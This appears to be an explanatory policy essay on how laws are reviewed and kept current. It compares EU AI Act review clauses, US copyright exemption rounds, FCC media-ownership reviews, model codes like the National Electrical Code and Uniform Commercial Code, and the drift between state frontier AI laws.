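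The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. According to Cooley, a company may not sell a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to generate such material. Under the preamble to the European Union's law, safeguards are judged partly by the state of the art, so the requirements can become stricter as filters improve, without another amendment.

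*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, objects that legislators bypassed the review process in Article 112. The groups agree that the harms are severe but call the ban rushed. They think it may lead companies to block lawful adult content, and they wanted proper consultation with the people the ban affects.

This is only partly right about procedure. Article 112 offers no separate route for changing the bans, so any new ban had to go through Parliament and the member states. Legislators did skip the assessment that should have come first, partly because the Commission was late with its report. The Commission's incident data ended in May 2025, months before the scandal, and already contained many cases of this kind. If the Commission had reported on time, or even by November, it could have consulted on the ban and included it in its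 own proposal.

A comparison with another gap suggests that the scandal did more than the review to bring about the nudifier ban. Campaigners also wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission flagged that issue in the same report but saw no immediate need to act because it lacked evidence that high-risk status would be insufficient, and legislators did not act either. The nudifier ban was also easier to pass because it was part of the Omnibus, and companies and governments needed that bill to pass before the high-risk duties began in August.

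### How EU reviews fare in general

The AI Act's first check was late, as were the reports on an older EU law. The EU's 1996 directive on databases created a property right for companies that invest in compiling data. It required the Commission to report on the directive by the end of 2000 and every three years after that, and to propose changes where necessary. The first report appeared in December 2005 and the second in April 2018, by which time the Commission should have published six.

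The 2005 report found no proof that the new right had increased the production of databases, and noted that a leading directory listed about the same number of European databases in 2004 as in 1998. Its options included repealing the right, but the Commission proposed none of them, and the right is still in force. Legislators narrowed it only in 2023, when the Data Act, a separate law on access to data, made clear that it does not cover data generated by connected devices.

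Reviews of the EU's data protection regulation have been more punctual. The Commission had to report by May 2020 and every four years afterwards, and its first two reports were one and two months late. In the first, it found that national authorities struggled to cooperate on cross-border cases, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about the regulation. It proposed a separate law on those cases in 2023, and legislators adopted it in 2025, five years after the first report.

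*Closing the Regulatory Cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) examined 216 evaluations of EU laws that the Commission carried out between 2000 and 2012, and found that they covered only part of the major legislation and varied widely in quality. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, reported in 2018 that the EU's system for reviewing its laws was well established but incomplete, partly because many review clauses left unclear what the Commission had to produce. The European Parliament's research service keeps a list of review clauses and their deadlines, so members can chase a missing report, but they cannot make the Commission act on it.

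### Copyright exemptions that expire every three years

A review in American copyright law works differently. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD, even for a purpose that copyright law otherwise allows. It foresaw that this could block legitimate uses, so it told the Librarian of Congress to decide every three years which uses to exempt. Anyone can file a petition. The Copyright Office hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian's decision has legal force without a vote in Congress.

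Each exemption lasts three years and then ends unless the Librarian grants it again. There were nine rounds from 2000 to 2024, and the first produced two exemptions. One of these let people examine the secret lists of websites that filtering software blocks. It lapsed in 2006 because its supporters offered no new evidence. Advocates for blind readers won an exemption for using read-aloud software on locked e-books in 2003 and have had to ask for it again in every round since.

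The best-known lapse concerned mobile phones. From 2006 the Librarian let owners unlock a phone to use it with another network. In 2012 the Librarian refused to extend this exemption to phones bought after January 2013. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored it in 2014. Since 2018 the Copyright Office has made renewal easier. Supporters of an existing exemption can file a short statement that the need continues, and the office relies on the old evidence if nobody raises a serious objection.

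Under this schedule, new technology comes up for review quickly. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, a petitioner asked for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI models. Researchers feared that the companies running the models would suspend their accounts, or that getting around safeguards would break the law on digital locks. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting good-faith research of this kind.

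The Librarian rejected the request in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The office found that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over their own services, such as their power to close accounts, and not from the copyright law. An exemption would not have stopped a company from banning a researcher. The petitioner got a reasoned answer in about 14 months, but the review could not fix a problem outside the rule it covered. Petitioners can try again in the round that ends in 2027.

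### Two decades of litigation over media ownership

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, has a stronger review duty than the European Commission. Since 1996 the FCC has had to review its limits on how many broadcast stations and other news outlets one company can own, at first every two years and, since 2004, every four. It must also "repeal or modify" any rule it finds is no longer in the public interest, and it has the power to do so itself.

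In 2003 the FCC decided that one of these rules was obsolete. The 1975 rule generally stopped a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. The FCC replaced it, along with other limits, and opponents sued. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the new limits back in 2004 because the FCC had not justified them well enough. In 2011 the court rejected a later version, mainly because the FCC had given the public too little notice. In 2016 it criticised the FCC for never completing its 2010 review, and noted that the 1975 ban was still in force more than a decade after the FCC had decided it was obsolete.

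The FCC then kept a version of the ban in 2016, under a Democratic majority, but repealed it in 2017 after Republicans gained the majority. The appeals court blocked the repeal in 2019, ruling that the FCC had not properly studied the effect on station ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), 18 years after the FCC had first tried to drop the rule. By then many local newspapers had closed or shrunk as their advertising moved online.

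The reviews stayed behind schedule after that case ended. The broadcasters' trade association asked another court to intervene, and the FCC finished its 2018 review on 26 December 2023, one day before that court's deadline. Broadcasters then sued over the result, and a third court struck down part of it in 2025.

### What makes a review change a rule

| | AI Act, yearly check | Copyright exemptions | Media-ownership rules |
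|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change? | The Commission finds a need | Anyone's petition, in a round every three years | The FCC finds a rule no longer serves the public interest |
| How long does it take? | Three to six months for the high-risk list once the Commission acts; as long as a new law takes for the bans | About 14 months | Up to 18 years |
| What can change? | High-risk uses by delegated act, bans by a new law | Only exemptions from one ban | The ownership limits themselves |
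| What happens if nobody acts? | Both lists stay | Exemptions end | The old rules stay |

Much of the difference comes from what happens when an agency misses its deadline, shown in the last row. If the Copyright Office missed one, every exemption would end, and people who rely on them would be breaking the law. If the Commission or the FCC is late, the old rule continues and the agency faces no consequences until somebody sues. These consequences matter more than how strongly a statute words the duty, since the FCC's duty was the strongest of the three.

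It also matters who brings the evidence. Copyright petitioners want something specific and have to document their need, while copyright owners have a reason to check their claims. The Commission had to assemble its own evidence for the AI Act and treated silence as agreement. But an organisation for blind readers has to spend money every three years to keep what it has already won, and groups that cannot afford to petition may never appear in the record.

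Quick decisions are easier when little is at stake. The loser of a copyright round can return in three years, so a lawsuit is seldom worth the cost. It was also unclear whether a lawsuit could succeed until 2024, when an appeals court ruled that the Librarian's decisions could be challenged under general administrative law. An FCC decision could allow mergers that would be hard to undo, so it was worth fighting over for years. Decisions about high-risk AI uses probably fall between the two, because the European Commission can remove a use it has added, but companies will have paid to comply in the meantime.

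Finally, a review can't assess how rules work in practice if nobody has applied them yet. This happens when a law counts its review date from adoption, as the AI Act does, and its duties start late. Legislators could avoid this by counting from the day the duties begin.

The EU could borrow from the copyright model without putting existing protections at risk. A national authority could nominate a new high-risk use, with evidence, and the Commission would have nine months to accept it or publish its reasons for refusing. If the Commission missed the deadline, the nomination would go to Parliament and the member states as a draft delegated act, and they would have their usual three months to object. Under this system, the member state that worried about therapy chatbots in May 2025 could have had a decision by February 2026, as long as the chatbots fitted one of the eight areas. The Commission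 would need enough staff to answer every nomination, or weak ones could get through unread.

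## Keeping copied laws in step after they change

A review that keeps one state's law current can also make it differ from the laws of other states that copied the same text. Copied laws start out alike, but each legislature revises its own copy on its own schedule.

Suppose three states pass the same chatbot law in the same year. Each requires a warning that the user is talking to a machine, and each defines a companion chatbot as a program marketed to consumers for companionship. In State A an agency reviews the definition every year and can change it. State B's law expires after three years. State C's law has no such device. People then stop buying separate companion products and confide in general assistants, so State A's agency drops the words about marketing in the second year. In the third, it extends the warning to anyone the program writes to on a user's behalf. State B's legislators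 mean to renew their law but run out of time. In year four, a company that operates in all three states faces these rules:

| What the company sells | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app | Warn users and anyone the app writes to | General consumer law only | Warn users |
| A general assistant that people confide in | Same as for the app | General consumer law only | No duty under the chatbot law |

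The company can cope by giving State A's warnings everywhere, because State A's rule includes the others.

After State B's law lapses, its legislators could match State A's law again by copying its current text, or State C's by re-enacting their own old law.

Copied laws are likely to drift apart even if legislatures seldom amend them. If each state has a chance $p$ of amending its copy in any year, and the states act independently, the chance that all $n$ copies remain unamended after $t$ years is $(1-p)^{nt}$. With a 10% chance a year, the chance that every copy remains unamended after three years is 39% for three copies and 4% for ten.

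### Changes made while copying

Legislators also alter laws as they copy them, which political scientists call reinvention. In *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking*, Henry Glick and Scott Hays (1991) found that later adopters changed the living-will laws they copied from other states. These laws let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. Event history analysis usually misses such changes because it records only whether a state adopted a policy.

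The frontier bills of 2026 follow the same pattern. New York and a Massachusetts bill followed California's text closely, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that most of the other bills added provisions. Two Illinois bills, for example, would have exempted from public-records requests anything the attorney general learned about safety incidents.

Later adopters can use evidence that the first state lacked, so they may improve a law by changing it as they copy it. But the first state must amend its own law to benefit from those changes. Illinois added outside audits to a template that California had written, and California's developers will face no audit under California law unless California's legislature copies the addition.

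### Referring to another government's law

A state can refer to another jurisdiction's law instead of copying its definition. Static incorporation adopts the text as it stood on a certain date, while dynamic incorporation also adopts later amendments. If State C had incorporated State A's definition dynamically, its law would have covered general assistants from the second year without a vote. State A's third-year change to who must be warned would not have carried over unless State C had also referred to State A's duty to warn. A static reference would have left State C with the original wording, as copying did.

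When a law refers to another law without saying whether later changes apply, courts have to decide. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court explained that a reference to a particular section normally adopts the text as it stood at the time, while a reference to a general body of law includes later changes to it. A 1945 act gave international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments' immunity had since narrowed, so the Court held that the organisations' immunity had narrowed too.

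This matters for the frontier laws because the Illinois text takes its definition of AI from a section of the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. An Illinois court that followed the Supreme Court's approach would probably keep the 2026 wording even if legislators later updated that section. If a court instead read the reference as dynamic, an amendment about voice cloning could change which models the frontier law covers. The definitions in California and New York would not change in either case.

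The main objection to dynamic incorporation is that it hands lawmaking to people the state's voters did not elect. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, examines the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to trade in wildlife or plants taken in breach of another country's law. He tests the Act against the constitutional rule that a bill must pass both chambers of Congress and go to the president. When another country widens its wildlife law, the Act can cover more conduct without either step.

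In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Dorf (2008) accepts that the method delegates lawmaking power but defends it within limits. It saves legislators work, can produce better rules and helps governments that would all gain from having the same rule. Dorf argues that the democratic loss grows as withdrawal becomes harder. A state legislature can end a reference to California's law with an ordinary bill, although a governor who likes California's rule could veto that bill. The state still gives up much less than a country that joins a supranational body it cannot easily leave.

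Congress has tried both methods with crimes on federal land, such as military bases, where it borrows the criminal law of the surrounding state. For more than a century the borrowing was static, so Congress had to re-enact the statute repeatedly to catch up with the states. It made the borrowing dynamic in 1948, and the Supreme Court upheld the change ten years later in *United States v. Sharpnack*. The legal scholar Joshua Divine wants more federal criminal law to work this way because it would reduce congressional inertia, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Criminal Law and Dynamic Incorporation*.

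Tying a law to another legislature's is risky because that legislature may have different aims. Colorado's income tax follows the federal definition of taxable income as Congress changes it. When Congress cut federal taxes in July 2025, the state's expected revenue fell by around $1 billion, and the governor called a special session to deal with the gap. Legislators also used that session to postpone the state's AI act. A state that tied its AI definitions to California's would seldom face a budget gap that large, but its law would also change in ways it did not expect.

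### The National Electrical Code

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring, and revises it every three years. A new edition has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and nearly all states adopt a specific edition rather than whichever is current. The table shows where the states stood in early December 2026, according to the *NEC® Adoption List* maintained by Mike Holt Enterprises, a company that trains electricians.

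| Edition in force | States |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 9, with Washington to follow on 31 December |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | Tennessee |
| 2008 | Indiana, for commercial buildings |
| No statewide edition | 6 |

Other counts differ slightly, partly because sources disagree about when a state has finished adopting an edition. Morris (2026), in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, put 19 states on the 2023 edition and six on the 2026 edition in September. Morris, relying on the association, listed Vermont as still adopting the 2023 edition in August 2026, while the training company dates its adoption to November 2025.

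States can fall far behind new editions of the National Electrical Code, but they can also catch up quickly. Pennsylvania moved to the 2020 edition on 1 January 2026, when the 2026 edition was already out. Wisconsin went straight from the 2017 edition to the 2023 one. Oklahoma adopted the 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions in September of 2021, 2022 and 2023 respectively, according to the State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions*.

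States can adopt new editions quickly partly because agencies, rather than legislatures, often do the work. Texas adopted the 2026 edition on 1 September 2026, in a year when its legislature held no regular session. In Minnesota, a committee went through the edition's changes in September 2025, with comments from the public (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025), and the edition took effect in August 2026.

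This system limits how the states' rules can differ, though it does not keep them identical. Forty-one states use one of three editions, so a contractor who crosses a state line can look up the local edition and its published changes. Local amendments complicate this, although Electrical Contractor's *Risky Business* reports that they are usually stricter than the code and respond to unusual local conditions. The three states in the chatbot example have no common text to return to, so after a few amendments a company would have to compare three separate laws line by line.

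### The Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code covers sales, bank payments and loans secured on property. Two private bodies, the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute, write it together. Each state enacts it as its own statute, so an amendment needs a vote in every state.

Their 2022 amendments dealt with digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The old code had no category for them, so a lender who took a borrower's bitcoin as security could protect its claim against other lenders only by filing a public notice. A lender can now also do so by taking control of the asset, which roughly means holding the exclusive power to transfer it. *Digital Assets in Commerce*, a set of slides published by the Maine Legislature, explains that states had begun writing their own laws to attract cryptocurrency businesses, which threatened to make the code differ from state to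 state.

The two bodies set up a study committee in 2019, and the Uniform Law Commission (2022) announced in July 2022 that it had approved the text. North Dakota was the first state to adopt it, in March 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *The UCC Enters the Modern Era, Tackles Digital Assets*, 2023). The count reached 25 by October 2024 (Kane Russell Coleman Logan, *Whoa, We're Half-Way There*, 2024) and 30 by June 2025 (Shadid, *Corporate and Commercial FLASHPOINTS June 2025*, 2025). New York became the 33rd jurisdiction in December 2025 by Equipment Finance News's count, or the 34th by Alston & Bird's (2025). Tennessee followed in April 2026, but several states still had not adopted the amendments in June 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments*, 2026).

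It took about five years to get from the study committee to the halfway point. Adoption then slowed, from 24 new jurisdictions in the 19 months after North Dakota to eight or nine in the next 14 months.

The delay can change which lender has priority. Suppose two lenders took security over the same bitcoin in 2021, the first by filing a notice and the second by holding the keys. In a state that adopted the amendments early, the second lender would generally have gained priority over the first on 1 July 2025, when the transition period ended. New York's transition period runs until June 2027, so the first lender keeps priority there for almost two years longer.

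The drafters reduced this problem with a rule on which state's law applies. A digital asset, or the system that records it, can name the jurisdiction whose law applies, and if neither does, the law of the District of Columbia applies. Lenders in different states can rely on the same law, at least in courts that have adopted the rule.

States also changed the Uniform Commercial Code amendments when adopting them. Five of the first eleven adopters deleted the rules on electronic money because they feared a federal digital currency, and New York adopted the amendments "in modified form", according to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026). A permanent editorial board issues commentaries on the code and discourages such changes, according to the American Law Institute's *Uniform Commercial Code*, but it cannot overrule a legislature.

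### Do the frontier laws have a shared way to update?

No single body keeps the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois consistent with one another. The official body that reviews each law advises only its own state's legislature. California's agency must take account of federal definitions but need not consider those of the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. That description will become less accurate each time one state amends its law and the others do not.

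If California raised its threshold to $10^{27}$ operations in 2028 and New York and Illinois stayed at $10^{26}$, a developer whose largest model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would be covered only by the New York and Illinois laws. Its workload would hardly change, since both states would still require a safety framework, but its employees in California would lose the whistleblower protection in California's act.

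The laws do share one updating mechanism, but it links them to federal rules instead of to one another. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a state agency can recognise a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule becomes a violation of state law. This is close to dynamic incorporation, except that a state official must approve the federal rule first.

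In California and New York, recognition of federal rules covers only reports of safety incidents. Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a federal standard qualifies there only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, all three states could accept it, and a developer could follow one rule. If Congress chose 15 days, California could accept it, but New York and Illinois probably could not. California's act also requires its emergency services office to withdraw recognition if a federal rule stops qualifying, which partly answers the objection that recognition hands over lawmaking. Recognition has no effect until a suitable federal rule exists.

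### Proposals for coordination between states

State legislators already have networks for drafting laws. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) convened a Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Its steering committee included the sponsors of the broad AI bills in Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas, but those bills ended up very different. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, members promised to share resources but added that one member's model bill did not imply endorsement by the others. Critics accused the Forum of importing European-style regulation, which it denied, but it withdrew in February 2025 to protect its reputation for neutrality.

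Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes the task force as a "standing forum" for developing basic safeguards and coordinating if necessary. The attorneys general could agree on how to read similar statutes, which would slow the divergence caused by differences in enforcement, but they cannot amend them.

The sponsors of the three frontier laws work together too. In September 2026 Senator Scott Wiener's office published a letter in which he and legislators from New York and Illinois urged AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. The letter included no proposal for a joint way to amend the states' laws.

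OpenAI wants the states' converging AI laws to lead to a national rule. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's global affairs chief, praises the states for aligning ahead of a federal standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that OpenAI's June blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. That would stop the state laws from drifting apart, but only Congress could then correct the text.

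An interstate compact, a binding contract between states, would leave the power to update copied laws with the states. Most states belong to an insurance compact whose commission writes standards for products such as life insurance. A new standard takes effect in every member state that does not opt out. A similar commission for AI could maintain one definition of a frontier model and change it in all participating states on the same day.

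The insurance compact has also faced the objection about delegation. Its standard let life insurers refuse to pay for a suicide within two years of the policy's purchase, but a Colorado statute set the limit at one year. In *Amica Life Insurance v. Wertz* (2020), Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not give the commission power to override a state statute. An AI commission would be safer from such a ruling if each legislature left the number out of its statute, because the commission would then have nothing to override. States might also need the consent of Congress if their compact encroached on federal power.

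A less ambitious option needs no new institution. In January 2029, the official bodies in all three states are due to give their advice in the same month for the first time. They could agree beforehand on one draft amendment and send it to all three legislatures with the same starting date. Each legislature could still change or ignore the draft, as states do with the commercial code, but all three would begin from the same text.
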